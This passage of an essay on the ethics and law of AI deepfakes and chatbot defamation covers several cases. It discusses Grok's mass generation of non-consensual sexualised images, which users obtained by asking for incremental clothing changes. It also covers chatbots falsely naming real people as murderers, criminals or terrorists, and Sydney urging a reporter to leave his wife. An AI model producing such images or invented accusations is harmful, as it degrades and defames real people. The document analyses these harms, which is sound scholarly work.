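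| Right | Hidden image | Disbelieved accusation | Flattering quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital self-representation | Unclear | No | No |
| Social identity free from tampering | No | No | Only if the falsehood was deliberate |
| Property in one's likeness | Left open | No | No |
| Authority over one's image and acts | Yes | No | Yes, if it extends to written words |

Only Kirkpatrick's right clearly condemns the hidden image, but it doesn't explain how serious the wrong is. Suppose the colleague also makes a hidden deepfake of the woman drinking a glass of water. He asked her permission for neither image, so he has usurped the same authority twice. Almost everyone who objects to the sexual image would still consider that image far worse. Young concludes that simulating a person once in private and immediately deleting the result may be only a weak infringement. Kirkpatrick thinks private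 deepfake pornography can be a serious wrong, but his reason is that the maker treats the woman as a prop for his gratification, which is an argument about dignity. A narrower right over sexual uses of one's likeness might help. Stone's *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* reports Benn's view that pornography requires the depicted person's permission even when AI generates it. But a defender of that right would still have to explain why sexual uses differ from other uses.

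None of the four rights gives the accountant a complaint about the disbelieved accusation. More surprisingly, none gives the accountant a complaint when an employer believes the chatbot and the accountant loses a job. The chatbot's statement still isn't a use of the accountant's likeness, and nobody has deliberately tampered with the accountant's identity. The consequential account does support a complaint in this case, because the accountant lost a job.

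Kirkpatrick devised the forged cheque to explain a sexual deepfake, but it fits the flattering quotation better. The speaker agrees with the sentence, just as Ann owed the £50. Quotation marks work rather like a signature, because readers take them as a sign that the words came from the speaker. The newspaper has in effect signed for her, even if she would have been happy to sign it herself.

She can make the same complaint against an editor who made an honest mistake. Similarly, if a bank clerk mixes up two customers and pays Ben £50 from Ann's account, Ann can object that she never authorised the payment, even if the clerk meant no disrespect and Ann owed Ben the money.

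## Sexual images made without consent

The three accounts disagree most about images that stay private. But in the winter of 2025–26, Grok posted sexual images of real people publicly on X, often in reply to the posts containing the original photographs.

### What Grok produced

According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), making and spreading a sexual deepfake used to require finding a suitable program, uploading photographs of the target, generating the image in private and then publishing it somewhere else. On X, a user could instead reply to a woman's photograph and tell Grok to change her clothes, and Grok posted the result in the same thread.

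xAI introduced the editing feature in December 2025. Interest exploded on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had generated, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report. In nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before.

Several groups have estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes a third collection. Fontana and colleagues studied images from after X had restricted the feature.

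| Researchers | Dates | Examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | 65% sexualised |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | About 3% led to a sexual image of a real person without consent |

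The share that Conger and her colleagues found implies at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains how the Center scaled that count up to a total of 4.6 million images, estimating that about three million were sexualised. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 overall. Because the sample contained so few, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

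Definitions are a bigger source of uncertainty. The Center counted swimwear as sexual, and according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, it did not examine the original photographs, the prompts or whether anyone had consented. Its count of three million could therefore include pictures of people who wanted them, as Musk did. Those pictures were probably a minority, since AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else.

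Fontana and colleagues used a much stricter test, which required the user to ask for a sexual image of a real person and Grok to comply. The fall from 65% to 3% therefore partly reflects the narrower definition. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting this test, and about 1,500 remained after human annotation. Of the people targeted, 81% appeared to be women or girls, and nearly a quarter were private individuals. Users rarely needed to ask for nudity outright, because they could ask for a shorter skirt, then thinner fabric, then a different pose.

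On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users, which Doe's lawsuit describes as a way to make more money from the victims. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports that on 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule didn't cover Grok's own website and app, where users could still generate images of full nudity and sexual acts, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images remained on the platform.

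### Investigations and lawsuits

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. By October it was deciding whether X had broken its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission also opened an investigation in January, under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, pointed out that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

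If those documents are accurate, xAI's conduct looks worse than the general carelessness behind an invented fraud conviction, because it is easy to predict that some users will use a tool that undresses people on those who haven't consented. Doe's lawsuit also alleges that xAI, in its published instructions, told Grok it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content". On the dignitary account, a company that knowingly offers such a service shows disregard for the people in the photographs, even though it doesn't know their names.

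KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes the four plaintiffs now in Doe's case. One woman says Grok posted at least six altered images of her in two days. Another is a man who had posted a shirtless photograph of himself. The fourth, known as South Carolina Roe, is not alleged to use X. She says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor, and she heard about it only after his arrest.

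The judge has let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Neither that ruling nor the refusal in September to pause or move the case determines whether xAI is liable.

Jess Asato, a British MP, has also sued, asking the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). In November Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl, sued over images that users had asked Grok to make under a photograph of her in a fur coat and hijab. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), some images removed the hijab and others showed a racial slur written on her forehead. She alleges that removing the hijab "specifically targeted her religious presentation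 and identity". She also says that when she complained, X hid the pictures from her but left them visible to everyone else.

These people describe what happened to them in different ways. Hendrix reports that Doe panicked at the thought that viewers would believe she had taken the picture herself, which is a complaint about harm. Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint about her hijab is largely about contempt. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who told Grok to delete an image immediately because "I didn’t give you my permission", an objection she could have made even if nobody had seen the image.

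Al-Khatahtbeh's account is also a problem for measuring the wrong by the victim's distress. If X hid the images from her, as she says, she didn't have to see them, but the damage to her standing was just as great.

### How common it is and what victims report

Before the Grok episode, Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024). About 2.2% said they had been victims. The share seems to be higher among young people. The child-protection organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in 17 said somebody had targeted them, and one in eight knew a victim.

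The two figures are hard to compare because the surveys used different questions and samples. Both also leave out anyone who, like the woman in the hidden image, doesn't know that a deepfake of them exists. South Carolina Roe would have answered "no" to such a survey until she learned of her father's arrest.

Fontana and colleagues summarise interviews that Clare McGlynn and others conducted with 75 people for a broader study of sexual image abuse. Participants described a rupture in their lives and relationships, isolation, and a lasting sense of threat. The sense of threat is understandable, since victims can't know who has saved a copy, and deleting a post may not even remove the original image. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that after X took some posts down, anyone with an image's direct address could still open it.

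These findings support the consequential account in ordinary cases. They also show why adding up lost work and bad nights understates the harm, since someone who stops posting photographs, leaves a group of friends or dreads every new colleague has lost something hard to measure. But interviews with people who know about their images can't establish whether an image wrongs someone who doesn't know it exists.

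### Does a label make it acceptable?

For *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace asked American adults to judge deepfakes that varied in what they showed and in whether they were labeled as fake. Respondents considered non-sexual deepfakes much less wrong when they were labeled, but labeling did not make sexual ones more acceptable. Most respondents wanted criminal penalties for people who create sexual deepfakes.

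If the wrong lay mainly in deceiving viewers, a label should have helped in both cases. The finding therefore counts against explaining sexual deepfakes as a kind of lie. It counts less clearly against the consequential account, because the respondents may have assumed that a labelled video would still humiliate the woman. The experiments with warnings suggest that some damage would indeed last.

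A later American survey by Brigham and colleagues, also summarised by Fontana and colleagues, asked about creating and sharing such images separately. Respondents strongly opposed both, especially when the image showed a sexual act, though their views varied with gender and with the maker's relationship to the person shown. So philosophers aren't the only people who think that making such an image is wrong even before it is shared. It is harder to test whether people would still think so if the image could never leak, because respondents may not believe that a leak is impossible.

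### Öhman's dilemma

Öhman used the thought experiment behind the hidden image to set out what he called the pervert's dilemma. It consists of three claims:

- It is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent.
- It is normally permissible to have a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent.
- If the person can never find out and nobody else can ever see the deepfake, it doesn't differ from the fantasy in any way that matters morally.

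Each claim is plausible, but they can't all be true, because any two of them imply that the remaining one is false.

Some obvious differences between deepfakes and sexual fantasies don't explain why a deepfake would be worse. The extra effort a deepfake may take doesn't explain it, because a long, elaborate fantasy is no worse than a brief one, and software has made deepfakes almost effortless anyway. A deepfake is also a file, whereas a fantasy exists only in someone's head, but Öhman can't see why that should matter in itself if nobody can share the file.

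He answers that the verdict depends on how much context we include. He thinks one hidden deepfake, considered in isolation, is as permissible as a fantasy, but deepfake pornography as a practice is wrong because it helps to reduce women to sexual objects. He argues that sexual fantasies are not a similarly gendered practice, citing a study in which men thought about sex 19 times a day and women 10 times, a gap no larger than the one for thoughts about food or sleep.

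Öhman compares the practice to an "Old South Ball" for which an all-white American fraternity hired black students to pose as slaves. The students agreed and were paid well, so it is hard to say that the fraternity wronged any of them individually. The party was still wrong, for reasons that can't be found by looking only at the contract.

The comparison is a good one, but it shows that an event can degrade a group without giving any particular member a special complaint, so it doesn't explain what the colleague did to the woman in his hidden image. Öhman himself says that removing one deepfake leaves the practice just as harmful, as removing one grain of sand from a heap still leaves a heap. The colleague could therefore say that his image makes no difference, and the woman it shows would have no better claim against him than any other woman. Kirkpatrick objects that a privileged man in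 a private deepfake seems to have a complaint too, which the degradation of a group doesn't explain either.

### An image "of" someone

Benn tries to fill this gap by comparing deepfakes with ordinary pornography instead of with fantasies. Agreeing to have sex is not the same as agreeing to be filmed having it. A landlord who hides a camera in a holiday flat and films a couple having sex wrongs them, even if there was nothing wrong with the sex. So a sexual image of someone needs that person's consent, separately from any consent to the acts it shows. Whether this applies to a deepfake depends on whether it is an image of the woman whose face it uses, given that she never did what it depicts.

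Benn distinguishes two senses in which an image can be "of" us. It can look like us, so that people can identify us from it, or it can have a material connection to us, as a photograph does because it records light that came from our bodies. A blurred nude photograph is still of the woman who stood in front of the camera in the second sense, even if she couldn't recognise herself in it. Benn quotes Susan Sontag's remark that we would probably prefer a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare to another magnificent portrait by Holbein.

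Resemblance alone may not be enough for an image to depict someone. In an example by Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling across sand happens to trace a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and Putnam denies that it has depicted him. A deepfake is different because its maker derived it from photographs of the woman it resembles.

Benn argues that heavy editing doesn't necessarily break the connection, because photographers have always edited. Victorian studios removed freckles and slimmed waists, and phone filters now alter a picture before anyone takes it, so there may be no untouched original. If a filter on a real nude photograph doesn't remove the need for consent, there is no obvious point at which further editing does. The connection can still become too weak to require consent, for instance if all that remains of a photograph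 is one pixel used to set a stranger's skin colour.

This explains why the deepfake is still of the woman, but not why a harmless holiday photograph should now require her consent. To explain that, Benn draws on Michael Rea, who noticed that the same nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe was pornography in *Hustler* but not in *Life*. Rea argues that an image is pornography if we can reasonably expect most of its intended audience to use it as pornography. By adding sexual material, the maker of a deepfake gives the woman's photograph a new use. She may have agreed to the photograph, and even to its publication, but not to its use as pornography.

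Benn's argument clearly implies that the hidden image is wrong, since its maker is its only viewer and uses it exactly as he intended. It also handles the case of the colleague who spends three months on a photorealistic nude painting better than Kirkpatrick's authority view does, because the painting resembles the woman and he based it on her. And it seems to cover the performer whose body appears under the borrowed face, who agreed to one film and has been used in another. The other accounts tend to omit her.

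Benn's argument is less successful against Öhman's claim about fantasies. A fantasy about a colleague also resembles her, and it too exists because the person having it has seen her. Benn can reply that a fantasy isn't pornography, since nobody has produced anything, but Öhman asked why producing something should matter if no one else can ever see it. Benn has shown that people who object to secret filming have a reason to object to deepfakes, but not quite why a deepfake kept private is wrong if a fantasy isn't.

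### A wrong without a breach of privacy

The landlord learns from his film what the couple look like naked and what they do in bed, but the colleague learns nothing about the woman from his deepfake, because the body in it isn't hers.

For this reason Benn denies that deepfake pornography violates privacy. If the original photograph was public and showed nothing intimate, using it does not intrude on anyone. The finished image only simulates an intrusion. The person depicted may still feel exposed, and Doe's lawsuit includes privacy claims among its eleven causes of action.

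If we widen "privacy" to include a say over whether others present us sexually at all, then whether our privacy is violated depends on whether we consented. Benn points out that people give up privacy every time they let someone into their bedroom, and that this is a violation only if they haven't agreed to it. The wider notion of privacy thus amounts to the rights-based account.

Defamation doesn't capture the wrong either. A sexual deepfake of a child misrepresents the child, but it shouldn't lower anyone's opinion of the child, who would be a victim if the scene were real. Benn thinks the temptation to see such an image as shameful for the child reveals a habit of blaming victims. An adult shown having consensual sex on film hasn't done anything disgraceful either, though she may still lose her job over it.

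### Is sex special?

In 2024 Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, sought €100,000 in damages over deepfake pornography of her. In *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, Räsänen (2026) asks us to compare those videos with a deepfake of her eating an apple. She consented to neither, yet almost everyone thinks the pornography is far worse. Since a lack of consent can't explain the difference, the explanation must be that there is something special about sex.

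Räsänen thinks this is a problem for people who accept OnlyFans, a site where performers sell sexual videos of themselves to subscribers. In his view, the natural defence of OnlyFans is that sex isn't special and can be as ordinary as eating or any other work. But if so, the fake pornography should be no worse than the fake apple. If sex is instead a private expression of love, that explains why the pornography is worse, but it also means OnlyFans is wrong. He doesn't say which view to give up, only that nobody can consistently accept OnlyFans and think pornographic deepfakes are worse than non-sexual ones. He adapts his argument from David Benatar, who claimed in 2002 that people who accept casual sex can't fully explain the wrongness of rape.

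One reply is that sexual deepfakes usually do more harm, but Räsänen answers that rape is wrong even when it causes no harm. Another is that a sexual deepfake is worse only for people who consider sex special. In that case, it would be less wrong to make one of a porn performer than of Meloni, and he doubts that many people believe this.

Räsänen spends longest on reputation, which he argues does not explain the wrong. Nobody thought less of the actor Will Smith after seeing a deepfake of him eating spaghetti, whereas a pornographic one might well have hurt his reputation. But Räsänen imagines a racist society in which people despise anyone who talks to a person of another race. A fake video of such a conversation would ruin the reputation of the man it showed, though the conversation itself would be innocent. If we blame the racists for that, we should also blame people who shame a woman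 for having had sex on camera. And if reputation did explain the wrong, pornographic deepfakes would not be wrong in a society where nobody thought less of the people shown in them.

The most promising reply comes from the philosopher Fiona Woollard, who holds that sexual autonomy, our control over our own sexual lives, matters more than other kinds of autonomy. Räsänen asks why it should, and suspects that the answer will again be that sex is special.

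Sex may well be special, but "special" can mean two different things. One view is that sex ought to be private and loving, which rules out OnlyFans. Another is only that it matters a great deal who decides about a person's sexual life, and on this view people are entitled to decide for themselves whether to use OnlyFans. Similarly, a woman may shave her head for charity, for a film role or because she is bored, but somebody who shaves it while she sleeps wrongs her far more than somebody who borrows her umbrella without asking. We can say this without believing that hair is sacred or that she should have kept it.

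Räsänen's argument therefore seems to fail, although his question to Woollard still deserves an answer. Part of the answer is that sex is one of the main ways people let others close or keep them at a distance. Another part is that people have long used sexual exposure to punish and silence others, women above all. Some of this could change, and sexual deepfakes might then become less serious, though they would still take a decision away from the person shown. That result doesn't seem absurd, since shaving somebody's head would also be less serious in a society where everyone wore wigs.

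The same reply helps the rights-based account explain why a hidden sexual image of a colleague is worse than a hidden image of her drinking a glass of water, which Kirkpatrick's authority view couldn't do. The difference makes sense if the seriousness of such a wrong depends on how much the decision matters to people. But defenders of the account must then say which decisions matter, and to do so they will probably have to appeal to people's interests and the social meaning of sex.

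### Where the law draws the line

A legislature can prohibit making a sexual deepfake, threatening to publish it, publishing it, or supplying the tool. Which of these it prohibits often reflects what it considers the wrong to be.

The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent if the publisher intends or causes harm, and to threaten publication in order to intimidate, extort or distress someone. The requirement of intended or actual harm fits the consequential account. For deepfakes of minors, the offense depends instead on whether the publisher intended to humiliate or degrade the child or to arouse someone, which is closer to the dignitary account. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

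The maker of the hidden image doesn't break this law, because he publishes nothing. Someone who published Doe's picture probably wouldn't break it either, since the Act covers nudity and sexual acts and the picture showed her in a bikini. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue. The deterrent effect of such laws is uncertain. Fontana and colleagues cite a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, which found that a new American regulation did not reduce activity on three forums where people make these images.

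England and Wales go further. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent, or threatening to, was already an offence there. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create one of an adult, or to ask somebody else to, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief in it. Parliament dropped a requirement in an earlier draft that prosecutors prove the maker wanted to distress or humiliate the victim or to get sexual gratification. The colleague therefore commits the offence whatever his motive, even if his encryption prevents anyone else from seeing the image.

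This is the clearest example of a law that fits the rights-based account, but the argument from consequences for a flat ban also supports the law. Lawmakers can therefore ban the hidden image without deciding whether it wrongs the woman.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI "nudification" systems, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A program that makes fake nude images of people wrongs nobody in particular until someone uses it, so the natural reason for banning it is the harm it is likely to do. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are what Europe needs most, since the Commission has yet to show that it can enforce the Digital Services Act against X.

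Minnesota has passed a law against nudification apps, and xAI has sued to block it. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is unsympathetic to the company but argues that the law is too broad. Huo's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports on a separate American case, in which people who say that AI tools turned pictures of them as children into abuse images are suing both xAI and Stability AI. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, allege that Stability AI released its models without adequate safeguards and that other firms built nudification apps on them.

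In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a bill that would amend copyright law so that people could object when others share realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or body without consent. It would also cover non-sexual imitations, make exceptions for parody and satire, and apply for 50 years after a person's death. The bill comes close to treating people as owners of their likenesses, but it would not cover images that are made and never shared.

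Using copyright law for this purpose has a practical advantage. In an experiment that Fontana and colleagues describe, researchers reported sexual images on X, some as non-consensual nudity and others as breaches of copyright. The copyright complaints quickly led to removals, while the complaints about consent led to none in three weeks. Under current law, though, the copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so a woman whose friend took the picture would have to ask the friend to complain. The Danish bill would give the claim to her.

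## Invented accusations and false biographies

Laws against sexual deepfakes don't protect someone whom a chatbot falsely describes as a murderer or a terrorist. The text doesn't show the person's face, usually nobody asked for a falsehood, and often only one person reads it.

### Four ways of getting a person wrong

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, the answer read like a summary of old news reports. It described two boys, aged 7 and 10, found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and a crime that had shocked the whole country. In the complaint it filed for him, noyb (2025) calls Holmen a "regular person" who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge. But the answer had his home town and his three sons right and came close to the boys' real age gap, so it can't be excused as being about another man with the same name. The complaint mentions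 no reader apart from Holmen. He wrote to OpenAI and got a standard reply. OpenAI told the BBC that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT.

Brian Hood, the mayor of a shire north of Melbourne, had years earlier alerted the authorities and the press to foreign bribery by agents of Securency, a banknote printer then owned by Australia's central bank. ChatGPT generated a false account in which he had helped to bribe officials in Indonesia and Malaysia and had gone to prison for it. His constituents told him about it, according to Tolen's *AI hallucinations: a defamation claim waiting to happen*. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) reports that Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice in March 2023, but that he never sued. A newer version of ChatGPT correctly described him as the whistleblower, and a lawsuit would have been expensive. He would also have had to prove how many people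 had seen the false answer.

Jeffery Battle teaches aeronautics and calls himself the Aerospace Professor. In 2023, while promoting his autobiography, he found that Microsoft's search engine Bing summarised his career correctly and then added, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The man sentenced was Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had tried to join the Taliban. Each statement was true of one of the two men, but joining them with "however" made both seem to be about the same person. As Browning recounts, Battle complained to Microsoft repeatedly, and the false result disappeared and came back several times. He sued for $25 million without a lawyer. In October 2024 a judge sent the case to private arbitration because Battle had accepted Microsoft's terms of service, so no court has decided whether Microsoft defamed him.

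Marietje Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament who works on technology policy at Stanford. A colleague there asked BlenderBot 3, a chatbot made by Meta, "Who is a terrorist?" It replied that the answer depended on whom you asked, then named Schaake and added an accurate account of her political career. Schaake told the New York Times that she had never done "anything remotely illegal". Futurism, retelling the Times story, guesses that her work on spyware led to the error.

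Nobody had typed in Schaake's name. Holmen could at least check how ChatGPT answered questions about him, but Schaake could hardly have thought to test a general question about terrorists. The answer might also have reached people who had never heard of her and had no reason to doubt it.

### Three ideas of reputation

All four people can complain about a threat to their reputation, but "reputation" can mean several things. Robert Post, an American legal scholar, found three ideas of it in defamation law: reputation as property, as honour and as dignity.

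Reputation can be seen as a kind of property that people build through their own work and then live on, like a shop's goodwill. Battle's lawsuit fits this view well, since he said the false summary had forced him to stop marketing his book and his business.

Honour comes with a social position, so a mayor doesn't earn the honour of the office the way a shop earns its customers. Money is a poor replacement for lost honour, and someone who has lost it mainly wants public vindication. Hood dropped the claim partly because, he said, he had succeeded in a media campaign about the truth.

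Dignity, in Post's sense, is the respect that members of a community owe one another simply as members. Holmen had no book sales or public office at stake, but calling a man the murderer of his own children implies that decent people should have nothing to do with him.

Property fits the consequential account because the injury is a loss we can at least try to count. Honour and dignity belong with the dignitary account. Honour is a form of social standing, which a person can lose, while dignity is closer to equal worth. Post's version of dignity depends on a community's rules of civility, though, so it isn't quite Kant's idea of worth.

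These differences matter in court. Judges in common-law countries have traditionally presumed that a serious libel does harm, without requiring proof of lost income. This presumption makes sense if the law is also upholding civility, but it would be a strange way to treat damage to property.

None of the three ideas fits the rights-based account, which is about who gets to decide. Even "property", which sounds closest, is Post's term for an asset that can lose value. Nobody can have the final say over their own reputation, because it consists of what other people think. So if a false accusation violates one of the accountant's rights, it must be a right to something other than a good reputation.

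### AI gossip

A false statement about someone in a private chat may spread beyond it. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) argues that chatbots can gossip, although they have no feelings and no interest in anyone's affairs. The paper defines gossip as something "juicy" that a speaker tells a hearer about an absent third person. "Juicy" means that it isn't common knowledge and typically concerns the breaking of a norm.

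Their main example is Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter. In 2023 he published a conversation in which Bing's chatbot, calling itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot. In the following months, people sent Roose screenshots of other companies' chatbots being oddly hostile to him. Google's Gemini accused him of sensationalism. Meta's Llama 3 wrote several paragraphs about his faults, ending with "I hate Kevin Roose".

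AI researchers think this probably happened because other developers had collected the online discussion of Sydney as training text. Krueger and Osler see a general danger that one system's damaging remark will get onto the web, and that another system will learn from it and perhaps embellish it. When people gossip, a listener who hears something too wild will object that the person wouldn't do that, and the speaker loses credibility. Krueger and Osler call gossip between AI systems "feral" because no listener can object before one model's output becomes another's training data.

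The Roose case is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. The researchers themselves attribute the link between the systems to a large amount of writing by people. A model trained on many articles about a reporter and the chatbot he brought down might well produce hostile remarks about him even if no other chatbot had made them first. Krueger and Osler reply that, as far as they know, no human had accused Roose of manipulating Sydney, but this is hard to establish because so many people discussed the story online.

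Chatbots also reject some false claims. According to Browning, Robby Starbuck, an activist who sued Meta because its chatbot had placed him at the 2021 Capitol riot, says that ChatGPT and Grok identified the claim as false and refused to repeat it.

Still, if false statements do spread from one chatbot to another, they become harder to detect. Two chatbots that guess independently will seldom invent the same crime, just as three chatbots each attributed a different dissertation to Adam Kalai. A reader can therefore catch many errors by asking a second chatbot. But if the second has learned from the first, the reader gets the same false answer twice and becomes more confident in it.

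A rival could exploit this by planting a story where developers are likely to collect it. Krueger and Osler call this user-to-bot gossip. Here someone does intend the falsehood, though the chatbot's reader never meets that person.

Krueger and Osler admit that some of their examples may be closer to plain slander than to gossip. They care more about the harms that the word "gossip" helps us notice, such as a "soft" blacklist, where an employer asks a chatbot about an applicant, gets a vaguely bad impression and calls another applicant instead. The rejected applicant never learns why.

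### Does the reader do wrong as well?

That employer seems to have treated the accountant badly. Suppose instead that he takes no action and simply believes the accountant is a fraudster. The philosopher Rima Basu thinks that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Basu imagines that you are returning from the restroom at a conference dinner when another diner mistakes you for a waiter and asks why you haven't refilled his water. Basu's point is that we care about what people believe of us, as well as what they do to us and say about us.

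*How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (Marušić and White, 2018) sets out a puzzle for this idea. Whether a belief would hurt the accountant has no bearing on whether it is true, so the hurt seems to be the wrong kind of reason for giving the belief up. And if the evidence for the belief is poor, the employer should give it up anyway, so the moral complaint seems to add nothing.

*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* defends the sceptical view that beliefs alone don't wrong people ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). Someone who reasons badly may be criticised for their conclusion, but typically they haven't wronged anyone and don't owe an apology. On this view, an employer who trusts a chatbot too much reasons badly, but he wrongs the accountant only if he acts on his belief.

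A more modest view, called moral encroachment, is that morality affects how much evidence a belief needs. On this view, a chatbot's answer might be enough to justify believing that someone works as an accountant, but not that the same person went to prison. Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, distinguishes this view from the claim that beliefs can wrong people, which she bases on the role beliefs play in our relationships.

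Her distinction helps with chatbots. Suppose a stranger and the accountant's brother read the same false answer and both believe it. The accountant could reasonably feel betrayed by the brother, who should at least have phoned. It is much less clear that the stranger owes an apology, particularly if the chatbot got everything else right, as ChatGPT did with Holmen's home town and sons. But the brother also knows the accountant's character, so a sceptic can say that he had better evidence and ignored it. That is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't seem to be all of it, because we also expect our families to ask us before they make up their minds.

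Many readers neither believe an accusation nor quite dismiss it. Holmen worried about people who think there is no smoke without fire. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) argues that beliefs can wrong people but that mere changes in probability can't, partly because forming a belief closes the inquiry. An employer who comes to think it slightly more likely, but still unlikely, that an accountant committed fraud hasn't closed the inquiry. But he may still hire someone else to be safe, and the accountant loses the job whether or not the employer believes the accusation. If the employer wrongs the accountant, he does so by treating a suspicion as settled without checking it.

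### The right to accurate data

Since no one can own a reputation, the rights-based account needs another right that covers false text. European data protection law offers one. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct mistakes without delay. The rule applies even if no one reads or believes the false text, and even if it causes no financial loss.

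In March 2025 noyb relied on this article when it complained to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the murder story and to fine-tune its model (train it further) so that it gives accurate results about him. It also asks the authority to limit the processing of his data during the investigation, and suggests a fine. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

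OpenAI's terms warn that output may not accurately reflect real people. noyb treats this as an admission that the company can't comply with the law, and argues that no disclaimer can cancel the duty of accuracy. In its complaint, noyb quickly infers a breach of that duty from the false answer, but a false answer doesn't show that OpenAI failed to take some reasonable step. If every false output is a breach regardless of the steps a company took, hardly any chatbot that answers questions about people can be lawful in Europe.

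False outputs about people are also hard to correct. A language model has no entry for Holmen that someone could edit, as a bank would edit a customer's address. Its knowledge of people is spread over billions of numbers that also affect its answers about everything else. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI faces fresh EU troubles over ChatGPT’s ‘hallucinations’* (2024) describes an earlier case in which ChatGPT gave a public figure the wrong birthday. noyb said OpenAI couldn't say where the information came from or what ChatGPT stored about him. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it in answers to certain prompts.

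noyb objects that a block merely hides the false data, and that the GDPR covers internal data as much as published data. It adds that Holmen can't be sure the story has gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. This may treat the model too much like a filing cabinet. As Kalai and colleagues showed, a model can make up facts about an obscure person that never appeared in its training text. There may be no stored murder to delete, only a tendency to guess when someone types in Holmen's name.

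A model's tendency to make a false claim is in some ways worse than a false record, because many different questions can trigger it. Blocking questions about Schaake wouldn't have stopped the chatbot from naming her when asked "Who is a terrorist?" After Microsoft removed the false summary of Battle, it reappeared elsewhere. Web search seems to have worked better for Holmen, since noyb reports that ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer once it began looking people up. But search would not necessarily have protected Battle, because Bing is a search engine and its summary linked to an encyclopedia article about the wrong man.

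noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, a year and eight months after filing, and the last update in its log dates from June 2025. By then Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. noyb had argued against this in the complaint, calling OpenAI's Dublin office "pro forma" and accusing the Irish regulator of protecting companies through inaction. The birthday complaint also went to Ireland. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority decided in 2024 that it wasn't solely responsible for the case, which was with an Irish complaints unit by January 2025.

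### One reader who doesn't believe it

If a chatbot invents a fraud conviction for an accountant and the only person who reads the story doesn't believe it, the accountant might have been wronged, been the target of an attempted wrong, or only been put at risk.

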